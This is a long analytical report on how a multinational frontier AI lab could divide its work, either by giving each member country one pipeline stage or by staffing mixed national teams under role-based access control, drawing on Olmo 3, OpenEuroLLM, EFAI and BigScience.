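# Dividing the work of a multinational AI lab: one stage per country, or mixed national teams

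## The two arrangements and the labs they are meant for

A multinational AI lab is an organisation that several states jointly fund, staff and control to develop AI models. The idea applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because few countries can afford to build one alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It also reproduces a projection that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A training run costs the same however many people later use the model, so states that train one together share a fixed cost. The cost of serving the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay to serve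 its own.

States that agree to share a lab must decide how to divide the work. They can give each member a whole stage, so that one country prepares the data and another trains the model, or they can put nationals of every member into every team and limit what each person may see. The choice affects what a member takes with it if it quits, whether one government can halt the project, how much effort goes into coordination, and how much members resent each other's access. No group of states has yet run a frontier lab either way, so the evidence comes from proposals, smaller AI collaborations and older multinational projects such as Airbus.

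### How a frontier model comes about

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Making a model means finding good values for the weights, and this work has five stages.

In the data stage, staff gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and split the text into short pieces called tokens. They then decide the data mixture, which is how much of each kind of data the model will train on, such as code, mathematics or Polish. Staff also commission material that isn't available on the web, such as worked solutions from doctors or programmers. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most frontier training data is public, but that companies usually produce the expert labelling, which is the most expensive part, privately and keep it to themselves.

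Engineers who work on training systems write the software that spreads a frontier model and its data over many thousands of chips, because the model does not fit on one chip and one chip would take far too long to train it. The software also keeps the chips synchronized, saves the state of the run at intervals and restarts the run when a chip fails. Poor software wastes machine time that the members have paid for.

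In pretraining, the weights start as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more likely. Trillions of tokens later, the model is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Because a full run is expensive, researchers first train many small models, fit curves to how their errors fall as size and data grow, and extrapolate to choose the settings for the large run.

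Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Staff train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test. In *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on how mid-sized democracies could build their own frontier lab, Anton Leicht writes that pretraining and post-training at scale have both become much more expensive since 2025. Research experiments and the lab's own coding agents also need a great deal of computing, so the price of a final training run, which newspapers often report, is a poor guide to what a lab spends.

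In evaluation, testers check what the model can do, where it fails, whether it could help someone with a dangerous task such as hacking, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. They test intermediate versions as well as the finished one, and the other teams use the results to change the mixture or the grader. Once the model is ready, the lab deploys it, which means running it for users.

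The things worth guarding in this process include the weights, the data mixture and the training methods. The weights are the finished model, stored as a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. The data mixture is much smaller, perhaps a few pages of proportions and filtering rules, although the datasets themselves are large. Training methods include the settings of a run, the design of tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and the tricks that keep a long run from going wrong. Some of this is in code, but much of it is in people's heads.

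Failed experiments are a lab's least obvious secret. A lab tries many ideas for each one it keeps, and a rival who learns which ones failed can avoid using computing time on them. A researcher can pass this on in a short conversation, and nobody can detect it afterwards from the rival's model. A lab can keep its weights on machines that block copying, but it has no comparable way to take back what an engineer remembers.

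### The arrangements and the four counts

Under one stage per country, each member owns, staffs and runs one stage of the pipeline, called a national module, and hands its output to the others. For example, the country responsible for pretraining receives a prepared dataset and passes on a base model. It can do this without knowing how the dataset was made or telling its partners how the training went. In principle, dividing the work by country therefore provides most of the secrecy the lab needs.

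In a lab with mixed teams, each team is still responsible for one function, but its staff are nationals of several or all member countries. The lab then has to keep some information secret among colleagues. It can use role-based access, which ties permissions to jobs, so anyone who works on the reinforcement-learning code can read it, whatever their nationality. It can also put information, such as the exact data mixture, into compartments that might be open only to named people who need it for their work.

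This report compares the arrangements on four counts. A member's departure is the most complicated of these because it does two kinds of damage. Leakage on exit is the knowledge and files that the leaver's staff can use at home afterwards. Loss on exit is the knowledge and capacity that the remaining members no longer have. An engineer who takes a method home does not remove it from the lab, so a departure can leak a great deal without making the remaining members any less capable. A departure that leaks very little can still leave them unable to train a model at all.

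A government can also disrupt the lab while remaining a member if its country controls a choke point, a stage that one member can stop alone because nobody else can do it. For instance, it could hold back a base model until it gets its way on something else. The usual remedy is a second source, another member able to take over the stage, but this costs money because two countries then maintain the same skill.

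The third count is coordination, which covers handovers between sites, duplicate facilities, meetings, security clearances, and arguments about whose stage caused a bad result. The fourth is resentment over unequal access. Under two-tier membership, some members' nationals or governments have less access than others'. With one stage per country, the inequality can arise unintentionally, because a country that works on evaluation does not learn from it how to pretrain a model. In mixed teams, two people at neighbouring desks can have unequal access.

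### Three proposals

Advocates of national specialisation cite Airbus as their precedent. France took avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson of Metagov, a research group on digital governance, propose applying this model to AI in *Airbus for AI* (2025), written with the researcher Robin Berjon and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. They want middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom to merge their existing national efforts into one "Public AI Company".

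Each state would name at least one national entity with high-level political backing and frontier ability in at least one component of AI development. It could be a private firm such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public lab such as Japan's RIKEN. A joint enterprise would coordinate model building (above all pretraining), the sharing of computing and expertise, marketing, and the product. The national entities would adapt the model to local languages and data, run it in local data centres, and deal with their own public.

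This is only partly one stage per country. In Tan and colleagues' proposal, some entities would contribute to joint pretraining, while others would act as "flag carriers", like national airlines, and deploy their own post-trained models. Over time, members would specialise in pretraining, evaluation, fine-tuning or deployment, according to what each turns out to be good at. Tan and colleagues would start with four labs and leave the legal form open. It could be a merger, a co-operative like the early Visa or a federation, but would most likely be something bespoke.

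Tan and colleagues' main argument for a consortium is that national labs and firms now compete with one another for markets, funding and prestige, and that none of them is large enough alone. They also recognise that the consortium has to move with the speed and coherence of a single lab, and that spreading ownership and operations over several countries makes that harder. Airbus is good evidence that governments will accept a division of labour by country and that a competitive product can come out of it. It is much weaker evidence that a training pipeline divides as well as an aircraft does, and Tan and colleagues say that aerospace in the 1960s differs from AI today in important ways.

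Leicht would avoid the problem by building a single lab from the start. The essay dates from June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5, with allied countries as collateral damage. Leicht thinks the most likely coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other states could pay for guaranteed access on lesser terms. The lab would be structured like a private company and led by people with exceptional research judgment, and the organisation below them would copy today's most successful AI developers. Leicht argues that "this is the only structure we know can make frontier AI models". Existing firms such as Mistral would contribute people, data and intellectual property, and their own structures would mostly disappear.

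Governments would stay out of the technical work. Each would appoint a "project czar", a senior figure of ministerial or similar rank with a team of policy experts, who would relay messages between the two sides and warn each when it was about to cross the other's limits. Governments would still provide most of the funding, roughly estimated at $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would buy about 3 million advanced AI chips and the data centres to house them. To hold the coalition together, Leicht wants members to commit most of their resources in a form they would forfeit by leaving early.

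Such a company is much closer to the mixed-team arrangement. If it hires the best people from the whole coalition, it has no reason to reserve pretraining for one nationality, and no member owns a stage that it could withhold. Members would still have some national leverage, because Leicht would spread offices over several cities and data centres over several countries. Leicht also concedes that some readers will take the plan as proof that such a company cannot work.

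The broader *Blueprint* of November 2025 has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The *Blueprint* proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strengths in AI, pool computing, talent and data. Much of the computing would come from machines that members already own or plan: Germany's Jupiter supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, France's Alice Recoque, and five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. A member could thus contribute largely machine time instead of cash. Pretraining would be a shared service.

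Abecassis and colleagues observe that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American labs years ago, so it counts researchers a partnership could try to recruit rather than people it already employs. Pooling of this kind also works with either arrangement, since a shared supercomputer can serve five national teams or one mixed team.

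The proposals differ most over scale, which affects how the lab could be organised. Abecassis and colleagues think that bridge powers need not match American spending in the short term, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as firms that came fairly close to the frontier for less. Leicht calls the low training costs quoted for Chinese models "wildly misleading" because they leave out the cost of experiments. If the cheaper route works, a few existing national labs could link up and keep most of their independence, but it is hard to see how they could do so if the project costs $500 billion.

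### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with operations starting in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years, alongside the public computing time. It is unclear how the two sums fit together.

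Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) adds a figure of 100 million chip-hours a year for the computing. The figure may be unreliable, because software agents write the site's articles and no human reads them before publication. If it is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously (100 million divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), which is roughly half as many as Jupiter has and less than a 250th of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. The chips may differ in power, but not by enough to close a gap that large.

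EFAI therefore aims to study new methods rather than outspend the leading labs on their existing one. Le Fil IA describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory that will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world. Leicht considers such bets long shots that are worth having in a portfolio but too uncertain to base a whole strategy on, since a lab with far more computing power would probably find any new method first. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about research that does not depend on matching others' scale. EFAI's non-profit form also goes against the advice of Tan and colleagues, who argue that non-profit research consortia have the wrong skills and incentives to bring a product to market. This objection matters less if EFAI's output is research.

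EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. The initials, the two leading states and the non-profit form all match. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, cited an internal document that set the earlier plan's launch for late March. If the two are the same project, it started about eight months late. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed agentic AI, reinforcement learning, physical AI and world models among the initiative's early research priorities. Before the expected launch, the think tank CFG asked for effective structures for sharing resources, appropriate security measures and agile governance.

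The summaries of the December launch do not cover those matters. They give sums of money, machine time and a starting date, but no staffing plan, division of work among the seven states, or terms on which a state could leave. It is therefore unclear whether a state will receive a stage, a quota of posts or neither. It is also unclear how much "open" covers. A lab that publishes its methods, weights and failed runs has little left for a departing member to take, but one that publishes only papers could still keep most of the secrets an ordinary company would.

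### The example lab

No real lab offers numbers to work with, so the lab in this example is invented. It has five members, A to E, each with 100 technical staff, and the five stages described above. Under one stage per country, A's staff handle data, B's training systems, C's pretraining, D's post-training and E's evaluation. Under mixed teams, each stage has 20 people from each member. Both arrangements put 100 people on every stage, so any difference between them comes from who works where. A real lab would not divide its staff so evenly, since there is no reason pretraining and evaluation should need equal numbers.

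Suppose that each member has a 4% chance of leaving in any given year, whatever the others do. It then has a 96% chance of staying. Five members over five years make 25 member-years, and the probability that nobody leaves in any of them is 0.96 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one exit is therefore

1 − 0.96^25 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Each member taken alone looks fairly dependable, with a chance of about 18% of leaving within the five years (1 − 0.96^5). The lab as a whole will more likely than not lose someone.

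The 4% is an assumption, and there is no record of departures from multinational frontier labs to replace it with. The chance of at least one exit depends heavily on this rate. It is about 22% at 1% a year, about 40% at 2%, and 88% at 8%.

The calculation also assumes that members leave independently of one another, which is probably false. Leicht expects the United States to court members one at a time, with data-centre investment or exemptions from export controls, and thinks any departure would unsettle an already unstable coalition. If one exit makes the next more likely, the chance of at least one exit stays at 64%, but the chance of two or more rises above the 23% that independence implies. If instead a single shock could hit all the members at once, with each member's own risk still at 4% a year, the lab would be more likely to get through five years intact. But if it didn't, it could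 lose C and D, and with them pretraining and post-training, in the same month.

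## Giving each country a stage: where the pipeline can be cut

If members A to E of the example lab each own one stage, every member builds on work it did not observe. That is tolerable when handovers are rare, when each member can do its job without knowing how its neighbour worked, and when the receiver can tell good work from bad. How far AI training meets those conditions depends on where the lab divides the pipeline. Most of the obvious boundaries, those between the five stages in their usual order, are the wrong places to divide it.

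### What makes a good boundary

The standard argument comes from software. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided a small program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text in two ways. The first division followed the order of the work: separate modules read the lines, rearranged their words, sorted the lines and printed them. Every module depended on how the program stored its text in memory, so changing the storage meant rewriting them all. In the second division, only one module depended on the storage format, and the others got characters from it through a fixed set of functions, so the same change affected only that module.

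Parnas concluded that designers should start with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, rather than with a flowchart of the processing steps. Each module should hide one of these decisions, so that other modules rely only on its interface, the fixed set of things it accepts and returns. Giving each country one stage goes against this advice, because a list of training stages is a flowchart of processing steps.

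Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School extended the idea from programs to whole industries in *Design Rules* (2000). Their main case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. Separate teams, and later separate companies, could design its processors, disk drives and printers. IBM first set design rules that specified which modules would exist, how they would connect and how to test each one. Teams could then try several versions of a module at once and keep the best without rebuilding the whole machine. But somebody has to understand the dependencies well enough to write the rules before the work begins, and any dependency they miss turns up when the teams put the parts together.

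### The dependency table

Engineers look for such dependencies with a design structure matrix, a square table with the same list of tasks down the side and along the top. In the version below, each stage's row shows what it receives and its column shows what it supplies. The stages are listed in working order, so entries below the blank diagonal are deliveries to a later stage and entries above it are feedback to an earlier one. If stages only passed work forward, there would be no entries above the diagonal.

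The entries draw on Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute published the data, code, intermediate models and logs along with the finished models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made its choices. The larger model has 32 billion weights, and its training would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is far less than training a frontier model costs, but frontier companies don't publish their recipes. The frequencies are judgements for a busy period of development, and "rare" means a few times per model.

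| Receiver | From A: data | From B: training systems | From C: pretraining | From D: post-training | From E: evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: data** | – | File format (rare) | Results of trial mixtures (daily) | Requests for instruction and reasoning data (weekly) | Weak subjects, test questions to remove (weekly) |
| **B: training systems** | Dataset sizes (rare) | – | Model design, speed and crash reports (daily) | Workload, crash reports (daily) | Testing workload (rare) |
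| **C: pretraining** | Datasets, tokenizer (weekly) | Training code and fixes (daily) | – | Results of trial post-training (weekly) | Scores of small models and checkpoints (daily) |
| **D: post-training** | Prompts, expert answers (weekly) | Reinforcement-learning code and fixes (daily) | Weights of candidate base models (weekly) | – | Scores and failures (daily) |
| **E: evaluation** | Searchable training text (rare) | Code that runs the models (rare) | Checkpoints (daily) | Candidate models (daily) | – |

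A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights partway through training, and a tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.

None of the 20 cells is empty, so there are handovers across every boundary in the pipeline. Nine of the entries are daily. Eight of those connect the two training stages with systems and evaluation, and the ninth takes trial results from pretraining back to data. A designer who wanted few handovers between countries would put most of that work in one place.

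File size is a minor problem. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the text for the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes for pretraining, 600 gigabytes for a later phase of base training and 180 gigabytes for post-training, at four bytes a token. A courier could carry all of it. Small, urgent messages are more of a problem, such as the news that a data mixture has made the model worse at mathematics.

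### What a receiver can work out

A dataset reveals a lot about the country that made it. C can count the languages and topics in A's text and read the commissioned material. C may also be able to infer how A chose what to discard, which is a large part of the work. The Olmo 3 team's first filters removed 84.6% of web documents, and removing duplicates cut the remainder by three-quarters. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If A did the same, C could compare the delivered dataset with the archive and train a classifier to imitate A's filter.

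Most tokenizers begin with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges hints at which languages the makers used. The weights show the model's design, including the number and width of its layers. D can also get a rough idea of what the model trained on by measuring how well it predicts different kinds of text. A single set of weights does not show which settings C tried and abandoned. D can learn more from a long series of checkpoints, which shows when each ability appeared and when C probably changed the data.

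Program code is an extreme case. If B sends readable code, C has B's full method, but if B sends only the compiled program, C can't repair an urgent fault itself. B can learn from C's reports how large C's model is and how C has spread it over the chips. E's scores reveal little about how it wrote its tests, but E can question the models as often as its work requires and could use the answers to train an imitation.

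The feedback in the upper half of the table matters most for secrecy, because it consists largely of reports on what did not work, and failed experiments are among the things a lab most wants to protect. For A to improve its data, for example, C has to tell it which mixtures failed. Deliveries to a later stage are mostly finished products. Dividing the work by country therefore hides less than it seems to, unless the members also stop sharing feedback.

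### Data and pretraining

Collecting text in one language is the easiest part of the pipeline to assign to a single country. A country that collects Polish text needs to know the file format, the permitted licences and the delivery date, and it can change its crawler or filters without telling anyone. Collecting expert answers in medicine or law is about as easy to separate, so the pooled cleaning and labelling that Abecassis and colleagues propose would suit a division by country. The Olmo 3 team worked in a similar way within one organisation. In the later phase of base training, its members tested individual data sources in quick, separate experiments before testing the whole mix centrally.

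The mixture is different, because Ettinger and colleagues could not have chosen it by inspecting the data alone. They had a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion. Code made up 1.5% of the pool but 6.9% of the mix, so the model saw the average piece of code about three times. Mathematical web pages rose from 0.4% of the pool to 2.6% of the mix. To find the mixture, the team trained many models with 30 million weights, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from those proportions. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted average score that repeated no source more than about four to seven times.

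Meanwhile the sources kept changing, as the team refined filters, added material and found faults. It therefore froze the proportions already found, treated the old mix as a single ingredient, and tested only the new or altered sources against it. This saves computing time, but in a divided lab each change would still require another delivery from A to C and another round of trials.

One could reply that A should run the trials itself, since they need little compute. The team's rule of thumb was to train five small models for each source or topic, so the 24 topics into which it sorted web pages would require 120 models. At roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training all 120 would take about 6.5 × 10^19 operations. The main run of the 32-billion-weight model would take about 1.1 × 10^24, some 16,000 times as many. A modest national cluster could train the small models.

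But A would need C's model design to make the small models good stand-ins, and E's tests to score them. It would also need to know how long C planned to train, because that determines how often each source repeats. With that much shared, the boundary hides very little. Parnas would advise keeping the decision in one place, so the mixture belongs with pretraining, and A's module should end at clean, labelled text.

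Even at this boundary, someone who can see the data from every country has to remove duplicates, because two countries that crawl the web will collect many of the same pages. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, compared the Norwegian parts of two large collections, HPLT and FineWeb. About 34% of the HPLT documents came from web addresses that also appear in FineWeb.

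### Pretraining and post-training

In principle, only one file, the base model's weights, has to pass from pre-training to post-training. Organisations with no contact often divide the work this way, because anyone can post-train an open-weight model. The "flag carriers" that Tan and colleagues imagine would also each post-train their own version of a common model. This works as long as the receiver accepts the base model without asking for changes to it.

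A lab that wants the best result prepares its base model with post-training in mind. After the main run, the Olmo 3 team did this through midtraining, which used a further 100 billion tokens of better and more specialised text. The team included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and compared candidate mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to it. In the example lab, midtraining would run on C's machines, but D would request material for it and judge the result, so it is hard to say which country should own the stage.

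The list of stages also changes from one model to the next. Olmo 3 uses its predecessor's tokenizer but has a new, separate phase in which the model learns to handle long documents. Baldwin and Clark's design rules depend on designers already knowing what the modules are. A treaty that gave each country a stage in 2024 might have left a phase added in 2025 without an owner.

Post-training also suffers if its staff know nothing about the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open research on reinforcement learning starts from models whose developers keep that data secret. If the data included the test questions, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one, because training brings out answers the model has already seen. D would therefore need at least the right to ask whether a given text was in A's or C's data.

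D also needs the weights. Post-training adjusts them directly, so they must be in the memory of the chips doing the work. Reinforcement learning needs them throughout, because each update changes the model's next attempts.

The simplest solution is for C to send D the file, but D's staff would then have a complete base model. Alternatively, C could keep the weights on its own machines and let D work on them remotely. D would upload examples, graders and code and receive scores and sample answers, much as customers do when they pay a company to fine-tune a closed model. But C's administrators could then read D's graders and data, which are most of what D has to hide. A neutral data centre with its own administrators could protect both countries if both trusted it.

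Remote work also requires many of C's machines at short notice. In the first step of post-training, the Olmo 3 team tested four learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each training step) at the same time, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This used about 37,000 chip-hours before preference training or reinforcement learning began. The team tested several rates because nobody can yet calculate the right settings for a new base model in advance.

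D could train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while leaving the base model unchanged. TrustLLM, another EU-funded consortium, produced adapters for Germanic languages, according to *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. With an adapter, D returns a smaller file, and several countries can add their own adapters to one base model. D still needs access to the base model, because it has to run that model to train the adapter.

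### Training systems and evaluation

Training software has well-defined interfaces, and thousands of developers use libraries written by people they will never meet, so B could feasibly build its module separately. That division is much less stable during a large run. The Olmo 3 team lost at least a day of its five-day reinforcement-learning run to stability problems, and cluster problems stretched an earlier step over several days. Systems work also affects the model's design. To reduce the computation needed for long documents, the team limited three out of every four layers to attending to the previous 4,096 tokens. B's engineers would have to be available whenever C or D was training, and would probably help decide what C trained.

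Evaluation consists of two jobs that belong in different places. The daily job is measuring small models and checkpoints so that the trainers can decide what to do next. After the first step of Olmo 3's post-training, the team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints before continuing. If E had to send its scores through a foreign ministry, the work would stop.

The final evaluation benefits from being separate from development, because people who see the same tests every day end up choosing whatever scores well on them. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them before its release. Another country could hold such tests, and its independence would make the results more credible to the other members.

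E and A still have to keep the secret tests out of the training text. If E gives A the questions, the tests are no longer secret, and if A lets E search the text, E sees A's data. Instead, each side could reduce every document to a short code, or fingerprint, and they could compare the codes for matches. Oepen and colleagues already find duplicates this way, computing a checksum of each document after removing punctuation and capitalization. They think this method probably misses documents that differ only slightly, and it would miss a reworded test question for the same reason.

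The pipeline is therefore better divided within stages than between them. The lab can separate language collection from the rest of the data stage, and the final examination from the rest of evaluation. The data mixture, the training software, both kinds of training and the daily measurements form a core whose teams exchange results all day. Either one country would have to run that core alone or several would have to staff it together.

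### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium that divides model-building by function. It aims to build a family of open models for all the official EU languages and several others. It has 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres, and a budget of €37.4 million, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The project runs from February 2025 to January 2028, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it.

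The partners divide the work into packages. The University of Oslo and the Spanish company Prompsit jointly coordinate training data. Model training and evaluation are separate packages, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen leads evaluation. In the task numbering given by Oepen and colleagues, deciding the mixture ("Dataset Composition") is a training task, while the data package covers building tools for selecting and combining texts. The consortium thus separated data collection from the mixture roughly where the Olmo 3 recipe suggests.

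A lead partner is responsible for each package, but the packages are not self-contained national projects. Staff from five partners in four countries wrote the first report on training data. The Tübingen institute leads evaluation, but it also works on instruction tuning and studies how to predict large training runs from small ones. Both the training and evaluation packages require searching the raw data, which Oepen and colleagues describe as technically difficult at tens of trillions of tokens.

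The data package delivered its first catalogue on 31 July 2025, the contractual date. It held five collections, about 110 terabytes after compression, on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* gives 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models, the first dataset release and the evaluation software. Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reports that the consortium's first official model, Prelude 9B, appeared on 3 December, about four months after that date.

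Prelude has 9 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes it as broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size, and among the strongest of those tested on multilingual benchmarks. It is only a base model, but the consortium promised a post-trained version within weeks. The consortium was also still packaging the data from the last phase of training. A 32-billion-weight model comes next, and the final models are due in January 2028.

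The delay is poor evidence against dividing the work, since the consortium was also short of computing power. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the coordinator Jan Hajič called this shortage the main remaining difficulty. The largest grant was over 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), which equals only about 1,140 chips running for a year. Tan and colleagues blame the consortium form itself. They argue that a competitor needs one product strategy, while such consortia have 20 separate research agendas. Prelude can't settle that argument, because it is a research release that nobody has tried to sell.

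Hajič (2025) said in *OpenEuroLLM*, a set of slides, that the project would determine the proportions of the mixture by experiment. To do so for Prelude, the consortium trained a range of models with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens each. The resulting mixture was about 80% English, mathematics and code, and 20% everything else. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, each trial took nearly 9% as much computing as Prelude. Trials of that size are far larger than the experiments A might run at home, which makes it still harder for any country but the one with the machines to choose the mixture.

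The entire main run used 1,024 chips on one machine, Leonardo in Bologna. The project also publishes its data, code and logs, so it has had little reason to find out how much partners can hide from one another.

### What a module agreement has to specify

Members that still choose national modules need a written agreement for each delivery. Airbus and ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, both lost time and money where parts from different countries did not fit. For a training pipeline, the terms might look like this:

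| Term | A delivers a text collection to C | C delivers a base model to D |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Files in a fixed format, with a version number, sources, licences and token counts by language | Weights or remote access to them, tokenizer, code that runs the model, and an agreed number of checkpoints |
| Acceptance test | Files arrive intact, and a small model trained on them beats one trained on the previous version | Agreed scores, and a fixed short course of post-training brings the model up to an agreed level |
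| Documentation | Filters already applied, known gaps, treatment of personal data | Model design, date of the newest data, instruction data already in the mix, known faults |
| Deadlines | A sample early, the full collection before C's machine time begins | A small model early, the full model later |
| Changes and faults | Time allowed for a corrected version, and C's right to inspect suspect documents | Time allowed for a repaired checkpoint, and D's right to see the training log |

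OpenEuroLLM's catalogue already covers much of the first column. It stores one document per line in a common format, keeps each version in its own directory, and includes scripts that check whether the files are complete. The curators expect to keep a superseded version for perhaps three to six months, so that nobody loses a dataset mid-experiment. For Prelude, OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens, or roughly 500 over the whole run. An agreement should state how many checkpoints D will receive, since they reveal more about C's methods than the final weights do.

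Writing the acceptance test is the hardest part. A checksum proves that a file arrived intact, but only training shows whether its contents are any good. Benchmark scores also fluctuate by chance. The Olmo 3 team measured the fluctuation across the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and dropped some benchmarks as too noisy. If the agreed margin is smaller than the usual fluctuation, whether A is judged to have broken its contract will depend on chance.

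Ordinary scores are not enough to judge a base model, because two models with similar scores may respond differently to post-training. OpenEuroLLM's *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) lists among the project's outputs post-trained models, which are meant to test how usable the pretrained ones are. In the example lab, neither C nor D should run this test alone, since C would want the model to pass and D might benefit from a failure in some other dispute. E could run it with a script that all the members had approved in advance.

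D needs only a few pages of documentation to use C's model, but to rebuild it, D would need something like the full Olmo 3 release, with data, code, settings and logs. The agreement has to specify which C owes, because the fuller version protects the other countries if C leaves but also reveals what the division was supposed to hide.

The schedule should include early, imperfect deliveries. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models with at most 7 billion weights, then quickly applied it to the large one. C could likewise give D a small model to start on months before the full one is ready. If a late dataset leaves 100,000 chips idle for a week, the delay costs about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour. A penalty clause could make A pay for that, but A's government may then prefer to deliver bad data on time.

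The agreement also has to settle who may use and publish the results. CORDIS lists a separate intellectual property plan and a handbook of roles and responsibilities among TrustLLM's deliverables. OpenEuroLLM's partners must give one another 30 days' notice before publishing. In a secret lab, members would also need a right to object, and they would have to agree on who decides when C wants to publish a method that D believes reveals one of D's own.

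## Mixing nationals in every team: how access by role is set up

If several member countries staff the core of the pipeline together, teams don't have to send datasets or base models across borders or negotiate acceptance tests for them. Instead, the lab has to decide what each of its 500 technical staff may open, and update that access when people change jobs, go home or learn that their government is leaving. Role-based access makes this manageable. It also ignores nationality, which suits a multinational lab until a government makes a rule based on nationality.

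### BigScience, a mixed lab without secrets

A mixed lab that keeps nothing secret needs to make very few of these decisions. One example is BigScience, a research workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated with French public research bodies in 2021 and 2022. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries joined working groups on subjects such as data, model design and evaluation, and any group could include people of any nationality. Their main product was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They trained it for about three and a half months on 384 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

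The participants published the code, the training logs and a diary of what went wrong, including repeated instability while training an earlier model with 104 billion weights. Newcomers from any country could therefore read about the failures as well as the successes.

BLOOM is good evidence that nationals of many countries can build a large model in shared teams, but we can't learn much about access rules from it, because BigScience hardly needed any. Its participants were volunteers rather than government delegates, and a researcher who left took nothing that wasn't already public. The group that ran the large training job was also much smaller than the membership, so a thousand people did not have to coordinate over one machine.

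### Users, roles and permissions

A lab can control access by listing, for every file or system, the people who may use it. For the example lab's 500 staff and, say, 200 controlled resources, such as code repositories, datasets and groups of machines, this requires 100,000 yes-or-no decisions. Someone has to revisit 200 of them whenever a person changes jobs.

Role-based access control grants people permissions through their jobs. The US standards agency NIST credits a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn with the first formal model. Most later work builds on *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996), which attaches permissions to roles and then makes users members of those roles. If the example lab has 15 roles and each person holds one, it needs 3,000 decisions about what the roles can access and 500 about who holds them. When someone changes jobs,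 the lab only has to remove them from one role and add them to another.

Sandhu and colleagues point out that a role joins a set of users to a set of permissions, while a user group is typically just a set of users. An auditor can therefore start from a role and find both who holds it and all the permissions it grants. The auditor could not do this with a group called "nationals of C", because any administrator could give the group access to any file.

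The model has four basic parts: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission is approval to do something to something, such as reading a log. A session is a period of work in which one user switches on some of the roles they hold. Write UA for the set of pairs that match users to roles, and PA for the set of pairs that match permissions to roles. A user *u* can switch on role *r* only if (*u*, *r*) is in UA, and what the user can do in session *s* is

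permissions(*s*) = every *p* for which (*p*, *r*) is in PA for at least one role *r* switched on in *s*.

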